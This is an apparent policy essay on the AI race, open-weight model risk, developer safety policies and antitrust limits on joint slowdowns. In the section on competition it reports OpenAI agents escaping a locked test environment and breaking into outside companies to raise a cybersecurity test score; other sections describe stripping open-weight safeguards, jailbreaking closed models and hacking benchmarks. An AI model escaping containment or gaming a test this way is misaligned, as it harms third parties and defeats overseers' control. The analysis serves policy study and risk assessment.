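Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied the same reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). As Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, they called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they all took care, but each believes it would do better by not taking care. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, expected to gain a lot from cooperating, would lose little if a rival broke its word, would gain little by breaking their own, and would all suffer badly in an all-out race.

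Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but their problem may be milder. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a developer that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone brings 5, each will race even when it is certain the other will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty for racing can solve it. If racing alone brings 3, each would prefer to slow down if the other did too, so they need only a reliable way to check that the other is slowing down.

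In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its frontier work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic meant it, and its rivals feel the same way, the developers are in the milder situation. Felstead describes how in 2023, when nobody could check whether developers had paused, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked them all to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

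In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They said that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

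The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel pressure to go fast, since they see the deadlines and the decisions. It is weaker evidence about how much the pressure has reduced testing. Some of the signers also lead or own shares in the companies that are ahead, and they might benefit from a slowdown that kept those companies ahead.

Calls for a joint slowdown continued in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In a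 letter released through the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Whether competition law would let the developers agree to slow down is a separate question.

Developers can cooperate in smaller ways that make mistrust less harmful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety tests, accident reports shared between developers, and shared computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if the project shared OpenAI's values and came close to human-level general AI first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.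 A company that kept such a promise would have an enmity of zero towards a qualifying rival.

### How open weights change the race

Open weights could make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how they affect the size of the leader's advantage, the number of competitors, what developers know about one another, and the rewards for winning.

The leading developer's safety depends directly on its lead over rivals. A published model gives every follower at least that model's abilities, but the leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of that rival and three months ahead of the best open-weight model. Without the open-weight model, the leader would still be only one month ahead. The open-weight model matters far more if the closed developers want to slow down together. If they stopped, then after about three months anyone could download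 a model as good as theirs, and they would start losing customers to it. Open weights therefore probably do more to shorten a joint slowdown than to speed up the race among today's leaders.

Even that may overstate the threat from followers. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier but not past it. If that's right, followers who learn from the leaders' outputs would slow down once the leaders stopped releasing better models, because they would have less to copy, though followers who do their own research would keep going.

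Open weights also lower the cost of entry. Dozens of developers now publish models, but most aren't trying to build the world's best model, and NTIA pointed out that they would still need the computing power to do it. The number of developers competing to build the best model has therefore grown much less than the number publishing models.

Rivals can test a published model as thoroughly as they like, so they learn exactly how good its developer is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this knowledge lowers the risk in some cases and raises it in others. They also suggest sharing technology to build trust and reduce enmity, which might work between two university laboratories but seems less likely to work between the US and China. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI more powerful than America's to gain permanent military superiority, and he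 wrote that this fear doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights.

Cheap open-weight models can also make the race safer by reducing the profit from being first. In the race model, enmity is how much worse it is for a developer to see a rival win than to win itself, including financially. If free models keep everyone's prices low, the winner earns little more than the loser, so developers have less reason to take risks. Under the formula, however, the race gets safer only if enmity shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead. If open weights cut the lead by two-thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1, enmity would also have to fall by two-thirds, from 0.5 to about 0.17, just to keep the leader's safety at 0.6.

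*The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, 2020) supports the idea that smaller prizes help. It models the race as a contest in which every team pays its costs but only one wins the main prize. The paper recommends taxing AI, partly because a tax would reduce what the teams could win. Free competing models also reduce those winnings, but open weights are a poor substitute for a tax because they make it cheaper to compete, while a tax makes it more expensive.

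Lower profits could also slow the race by discouraging investment, as in the contract example. Evidence from other industries suggests that this depends on how close the competitors are. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, used patents and profit margins to study British companies and found that innovation rose and then fell as competition increased. More competition pushes closely matched companies to innovate to get ahead of their rivals, but it discourages companies that are far behind the leader, because catching up no longer pays.

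The leading AI developers are closely matched, so on this theory more competition should make them go faster. Investment shows little sign of slowing, and Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Open weights have probably sped up the race so far, though British companies of the 1970s and 1980s are weak evidence for how AI developers will behave. That could change if open-weight models start taking the hard, well-paid work that has financed the closed ones.

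### What safety policies allow when rivals are careless

Developers have written plans for how to respond to rivals who take less care. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that decides which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement on September 1, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the policy.

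An open-weight release could easily trigger such a clause. Users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards, so a model with a dangerous ability is unlikely to have protections comparable to those of a closed service. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, although its last condition would still require stronger protections than the open-weight model has.

Williams and Freund trace the changes to Anthropic's clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a competitor reached one of the danger levels, or was about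 to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and turned several of its more demanding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 justifies the change by describing a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

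An appendix covers what Anthropic will do when it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors can all make such a case, it will match or exceed their safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but its firm promise to wait depends on its lead, much as the leader's safety does in the race model. A free model three months behind might therefore be enough to end the delay.

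In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on slow government action and unclear test results as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Some of the old policy's later requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest standard of protection against theft of a model's weights is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

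Williams and Freund thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to see the new policy more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep the old promise. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard and would now publish regular assessments of its models' overall risk. Their main remaining worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without publishing similar assessments.

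These clauses show that developers expect competitive pressure, but they aren't evidence that anyone has yet removed a safeguard because of it. They also allow standards to slip gradually. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. Each can truthfully say it added very little to the existing risk, but together they have added ten points. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

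### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 lets us see how developers respond when an open-weight model suddenly catches up. K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese developers it accused of stealing US research through distillation. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies shared a position at odds with supporters of open models. Administration adviser David Sacks warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture.

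Two days later a group of companies led by Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison counts 235 companies among its signers. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, only days after OpenAI had seemed to oppose open weights. OpenAI's apparent change of position more likely reflects commercial and political calculation than new evidence about safety.

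Anthropic did not sign. In the July 27 post, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models and admitted that a ban would protect US companies from competition. He asked instead for stricter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, but the tests would apply to Anthropic as well.

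Axios and Willison describe lobbying after K3, not the shorter tests or rushed releases we would expect if competition from open weights immediately made developers careless. K3's clearest effect on safety was to strengthen an argument against slowing down. Axios reported on July 30 that US developers and officials feared that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead, because its open-weight models were closing the gap. Developers can sincerely believe this argument and also use it as an excuse not to slow down.

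### Competition as a reason to take care

Some events that summer didn't fit the race model well. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August OpenAI also halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring would increase the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false, they would stop the process that had caused it.

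OpenAI did all this within weeks of K3's release, with Anthropic and Google close by. Competitive pressure should have prevented a team with so small a lead from doing so. One explanation is that the accident was OpenAI's own, so the company itself bore the embarrassment, legal risk and loss of trust. The pause was also limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with stronger safeguards because it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber-attack skill.

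Companies can also compete to look safer. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" when it published its first safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies. These policies later served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Under its current policy, Anthropic will try to match any competitor's safeguard that works significantly better than its own and costs no more.

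Buyers give developers another reason to take care, because a company that hands its accounts to an AI agent wants one that won't invent figures or break into a supplier's network. This pressure works best when a mistake would hurt the customer, and it protects bystanders much less. Some customers may prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer harmless requests, just as the drivers in New York preferred a lenient garage.

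In the race model, a single team has no reason to skimp on safety, but a real monopolist might skip tests to save money. The EU's antitrust chief sees having several developers as a way to reduce risk. It also makes it easier to stop one of them. When US export controls cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Vercel's customers could use other developers' models in the meantime. Cutting it off would have been much harder for officials if every hospital and bank had relied on that one model.

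## How much risk the release of weights adds

US officials could cut off Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled every copy, which would not have been possible if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. How much this matters depends on what criminals could do without the download. If they can already get similar tools elsewhere, releasing another model's weights probably won't cause much additional crime.

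### What counts as added risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) considers only deliberate misuse when measuring it, and compares open-weight models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. NTIA made similar comparisons in its 2024 report, but also compared each new release with the open-weight models already public.

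The estimate of added risk can vary greatly with the comparison chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers using ordinary tools would break into 1,000 companies a year. Closed models, whose safeguards hackers sometimes get around, raise the number to 1,100. The open-weight models already published raise it to 1,250, and a new one would raise it to 1,270. A developer who says the new model adds 20 break-ins and a critic who says open weights as a whole add 170 are both right. NTIA would count the 20, because a government that restricts the new model can't withdraw the old ones. But NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

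### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk and applied them to tools that automatically search software for security flaws. The assessor first identifies the threat, including who might attack and with what resources. In this case, the attackers range from lone hackers to governments. The assessor then estimates the risk without open-weight models. Attackers have used automated tools for years, and they have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Next, the assessor examines existing defences. Companies search their own software with the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough to get in.

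The assessor looks for evidence of added risk only after that. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully for this purpose. They also doubted that closed developers could stop such use, because a criminal looking for flaws and a company checking its own code send very similar requests. The assessor then considers how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems they were protecting. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that AI would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

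The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts make them and had already caused documented harm. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the method's steps.

In a biological case, the threat might be a small group that wants to start an outbreak. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in libraries and on the web. Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models did not significantly improve access to it, and a lack of information may not be the main obstacle. Existing defences include checks by DNA suppliers on customers' orders. The added risk therefore depends mostly on whether a model can make up for missing laboratory skill.

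The evidence on whether AI models could help people make biological weapons has become less reassuring. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. The uncertainty is larger than for cyberattacks because researchers have to test models on harmless substitutes for the real task. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a well-known biology test with four options per question. They had to remove many questions before the test measured knowledge.

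### Why irreversibility matters

A developer that publishes weights can't recall them or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Tse and colleagues add that a business can weaken the safeguards by accident when it trains a model on its own harmless documents. If the developer fixes a fault, the fix protects only the users who install it.

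Closed models also carry some risk, since users sometimes trick them into giving forbidden answers. But a developer can publish a closed model's weights later and can't undo the publication, so waiting is more valuable for open releases. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Three months of testing would show which, but the public would lose a tenth of the model's benefits because of the delay.

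| Choice | If the model is harmless (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, then decide | gain of $90 million | $0 | gain of $81 million |
| Publish the weights at once | gain of $100 million | loss of $500 million | gain of $40 million |
| Offer it as a closed model at once | gain of $100 million | loss of $20 million | gain of $88 million |

With the same model and the same odds, the closed developer does better by releasing immediately, because it can withdraw the model if the tests go badly, while the open developer does better by waiting. The example slightly favours the closed model by assuming that buyers gain as much from it as from an open one.

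According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after selected security partners had tested the model in controlled settings and Z.ai had then offered it more widely as a hosted service. So an open developer can test a model before publishing its weights and still compete, at least when its lead is longer than the delay.

### What testers have found

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI carried out the most thorough public pre-release test of an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused a request,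 then trained it further in biology and hacking.

The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a leading DeepSeek model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the altered model stayed below its "High" danger level.

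These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But in biology they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, which was not available to the public. Attackers would have had to get around the safeguards on the ordinary o3, so gpt-oss may have added more to what they could do than the scores suggest.

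The same problem affects government tests of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test called ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. About two weeks later, CAISI reported 32% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

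The open models may have added more risk than these figures suggest. Models much better at hacking already existed, but the testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. A criminal's realistic alternative to Kimi K3 was a stronger model that might refuse, report the request or close the account, so a weaker model without those obstacles can still add risk.

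The open models' safeguards did little to prevent this. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI tested refusals. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI did not test altered copies of the model, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

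Low prices help attackers as well as ordinary buyers. In July 2026 AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so any of these models might fail against a well-defended company. But an attacker with a cheap model can afford to try many badly defended companies.

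Open models have since improved quickly. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new, better-protected networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no requests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

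In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had no evidence that open-weight models could help much with finding and exploiting security flaws. There is now plenty of evidence that they can, although it comes mainly from tests and doesn't show how many real attacks the models have caused.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually wait until near the end of training, after a model has learned dangerous material, to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred further training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. They tried keeping the material out of the model from the start.

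The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. A list of key terms flagged about 8% of the documents. In the strictest version, the team removed all the flagged documents. In a less strict version, a second program returned the harmless ones during the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

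The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

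OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Texts on the same subject tend to cover much of the same material, so filtering probably has to be nearly complete to work.

Complete filtering withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to reduce this problem, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject and arranged the training so that most of what the model learned about virology, for example, ended up in the virology module. The developer can then delete that module and keep the rest. It could publish the weights without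 the module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories as a closed service.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Deleting modules worked about as well as training five separate filtered models and took a fifth as much training. The bigger the model, the further behind it fell in the removed abilities. When only half the training data had subject labels, deleting the modules left the model with as much knowledge of the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model gains in 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

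Developers don't yet know whether this would work on a leading model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 560 times as large as the largest model in the experiment. Roland and colleagues also simulated a weak attacker, who retrained the model on only about half a million tokens. They have not tested whether the separation survives the later stages of training.

If the method works at full size, buyers could keep most of the benefits of open weights without the most dangerous abilities. That seems more likely in biology than in hacking. Few companies need a model that understands dangerous viruses, but finding flaws in code takes similar skills to writing it, and coding is one of the things buyers pay most for. Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may be too closely connected to separate.

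### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Releasing a model's weights can help both attackers and defenders, so the overall effect depends on who gains more. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued on July 24 that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after publishing them. But they thought that many independent teams would find and fix more flaws than a few closed developers could, and that thieves or spies could also break into closed developers' systems.

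In his July 27 reply for Anthropic, Amodei disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for developing and supplying Covid-19 vaccines.

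The letter's argument is strongest for defenders who can't get the best closed models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so a small hospital's security staff may have nothing comparable to use except an open-weight model. An open model also won't refuse to help them test their own network. And when someone fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can install the fix at almost no cost.

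Not all users install a repair promptly, though. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay before users received one. Attackers then only need to be faster than the update, and cheap AI makes them faster. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. If outsiders find a flaw in a program, its maintainers can remove it from the next version, and users have every reason to upgrade. But people who want a dangerous ability that outsiders found in a published model will keep the old copy.

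Amodei's argument about biology is more persuasive than a general claim about all misuse would be. Open models could help vaccine researchers as well as attackers, but a vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, which takes much longer than downloading a model. Both sides have commercial interests, since many of the signers use or host open models and Anthropic competes with them.

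Amodei wanted tests before release to settle the question, but tests can show only what a model is able to do, not how quickly thousands of hospitals will update their software or how soon a country could produce a vaccine. Tse and colleagues include these factors in their assessment as "societal resilience", so the same model may be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to measure, and that people tend to interpret them according to what they already care about most.

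### A baseline that rises with every release

Risk can rise gradually under a regulator that judges one release at a time, just as it can under developers' safety policies, even if the regulator estimates marginal risk perfectly. In the break-in example, suppose the regulator blocks any release that adds more than 25 break-ins a year. Five releases that add 20 each would all pass and raise the total from 1,250 to 1,350, but the regulator would block a single release that added all 100. The rule therefore favours developers that release often in small steps, although the public ends up with the same risk.

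New open-weight models often surpass earlier ones by only a small margin. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, yet it was more capable than any previous open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to high or critical levels of danger without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, for the same concern and for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

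Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether blocking a particular release would help. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in 60 days, blocking this one prevents only about three of the 20 yearly break-ins, and buyers lose two months of cheaper or better service. But every developer can argue that blocking its model would do little because another will soon follow, so the total risk keeps rising.

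Closed models also raise the baseline, after a delay. A closed model with good safeguards may add little risk at release. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November anyone could download a model that matched it in AISI's new tests. AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open-weight models had broadly held since July, while the ability available to everyone had increased. A regulator that watched only the lag would have missed that increase.

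A regulator that judges each release separately can miss this step from guarded to unguarded ability. It might approve a closed model because the safeguards work, then approve an open model because the closed one can already do the same things. To avoid this, it would have to compare the open model with what people can get from the closed one while its safeguards are on.

Tse and colleagues recommend stricter testing for open models that match or exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. That would save small developers a lot of work, but the cutoff for lighter checks rises as the best closed models improve. An open model that trails the frontier in 2027 may be more dangerous than the best closed model of 2025. Tse and colleagues partly address this by setting some fixed limits and telling developers to review periodically whether the total risk has changed what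 is safe to release. A regulator could similarly compare each release with models from a fixed date as well as with the latest model.

It would need to choose the limit early because, as NTIA warned, evidence that justifies a restriction may appear only after the weights are public. No single country can keep the baseline from rising. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model in China, an American regulator that blocks a similar US model a week later protects almost nobody and leaves buyers with one fewer supplier. The regulator would do more good by using the months before an open model catches up to get software fixed and DNA orders checked.

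## Whether competition law can count safety in favour of an agreement

Developers could try to limit these risks without waiting for a regulator by agreeing among themselves to test for longer, keep the weights of their most capable models private, or stop training for a while. But any such agreement makes them compete less, and competition law exists largely to prevent agreements that do that. A US court would probably refuse to count the safety of bystanders in the agreement's favour, however good the evidence, while EU law leaves a little more room to count it.

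### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without considering the competitors' reasons. If three bakers agree to sell no more than 500 loaves a day each, the agreement is illegal even if they only wanted to spare their staff the night shift. The rule occasionally condemns a harmless agreement, but it saves courts from long trials about practices that nearly always hurt buyers.

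Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them offer a product that none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can then argue that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. If that argument fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Despite the rule's name, the court considers only whether the agreement does competition more good than harm, not whether it is sensible.

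An agreement to limit output can sometimes escape the per se rule. Felstead points to two exceptions in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. Courts may use the rule of reason if they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist without some agreement, as football couldn't exist unless the teams agreed on the rules. AI developers could invoke the first exception, but not the second, because language models already exist without such an agreement. They might still lose under the rule of reason, as the college association did.

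### The engineers' safety defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A town that wanted a bridge had to choose an engineer by reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the town could approach another engineer, but it could never compare two offers. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban but argued that it protected safety, because engineers who won work with low bids would skimp on the design.

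AI developers who agreed to hold back would have to argue in much the same way:

1. Competition pushes suppliers to take less care.
2. Taking less care puts people in danger.
3. The agreement relieves the pressure.
4. The danger it prevents matters more than what buyers lose.
5. A court may therefore find the agreement reasonable.

The Supreme Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. It rejected the defence without having to decide how great the danger was or whether the ban reduced it. By passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already decided that competition is the right policy, and an industry can't ask a judge to decide otherwise for its own trade. The Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also worried that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act, because badly made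 cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people.

The engineers would therefore have lost even with better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pact between AI developers costs buyers $50 million a year and spares bystanders an expected $500 million of harm. Under the precedent from the engineers' case, a court would count the $50 million against the pact and nothing in its favour.

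The Court left room for rules that make competition fairer without ending it, and might have upheld a rule against deceptively low bids. By analogy, developers have a better chance of defending a rule that requires everyone to test for a particular danger than one that bans release.

The Court has kept to this position. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous decision about limits on benefits for college athletes, it cited the engineers' case as an example of how it has regularly refused to excuse restraints that serve social aims. It said that anyone who wants competition to give way to another aim should ask Congress.

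### Whether harm to outsiders makes AI different

Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause in AI development, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A careless developer would not lose these people as customers, so the usual reason for trusting competition does not apply.

But the engineers' case involved outsiders too. The town bought the bridge, and anyone driving across it would suffer if it fell. The Court mentioned harm to "the public at large" but still rejected the defence.

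Developers may have a weaker case when the harm they want to prevent falls on people who aren't their customers. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that an agreement gives buyers something they want. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients who can't easily judge a dentist's claims, and told the lower court to look more closely. AI developers could similarly argue that a shared safety test helps hospitals compare models. Protecting customers can therefore count as a benefit to competition, but it is hard to see how protecting people who buy nothing would.

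The scale of the possible harm is a better argument. A bad bridge might kill dozens of people, but an epidemic could kill far more, so a judge might hesitate to condemn outright an agreement meant to prevent one. That could persuade the court to use the rule of reason, which would let the developers present their evidence, but they would still have to explain how preventing an epidemic helps competition. The bystander argument is weak in court, though it is a strong reason for Congress to act.

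### From one developer acting alone to a joint pause

Developers can hold back in many ways, and the legal risk depends mostly on what they promise one another.

If Amazon alone decides not to publish its next model's weights, section 1 doesn't apply, because there is no agreement. That remains true if Meta notices and does the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own to suggest a conspiracy. Talking about the decision is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call how a price war with its main rival might end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted, and settled with Valassis in 2006. A chief executive who publicly offers to withhold weights if others do the same could face a similar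 complaint.

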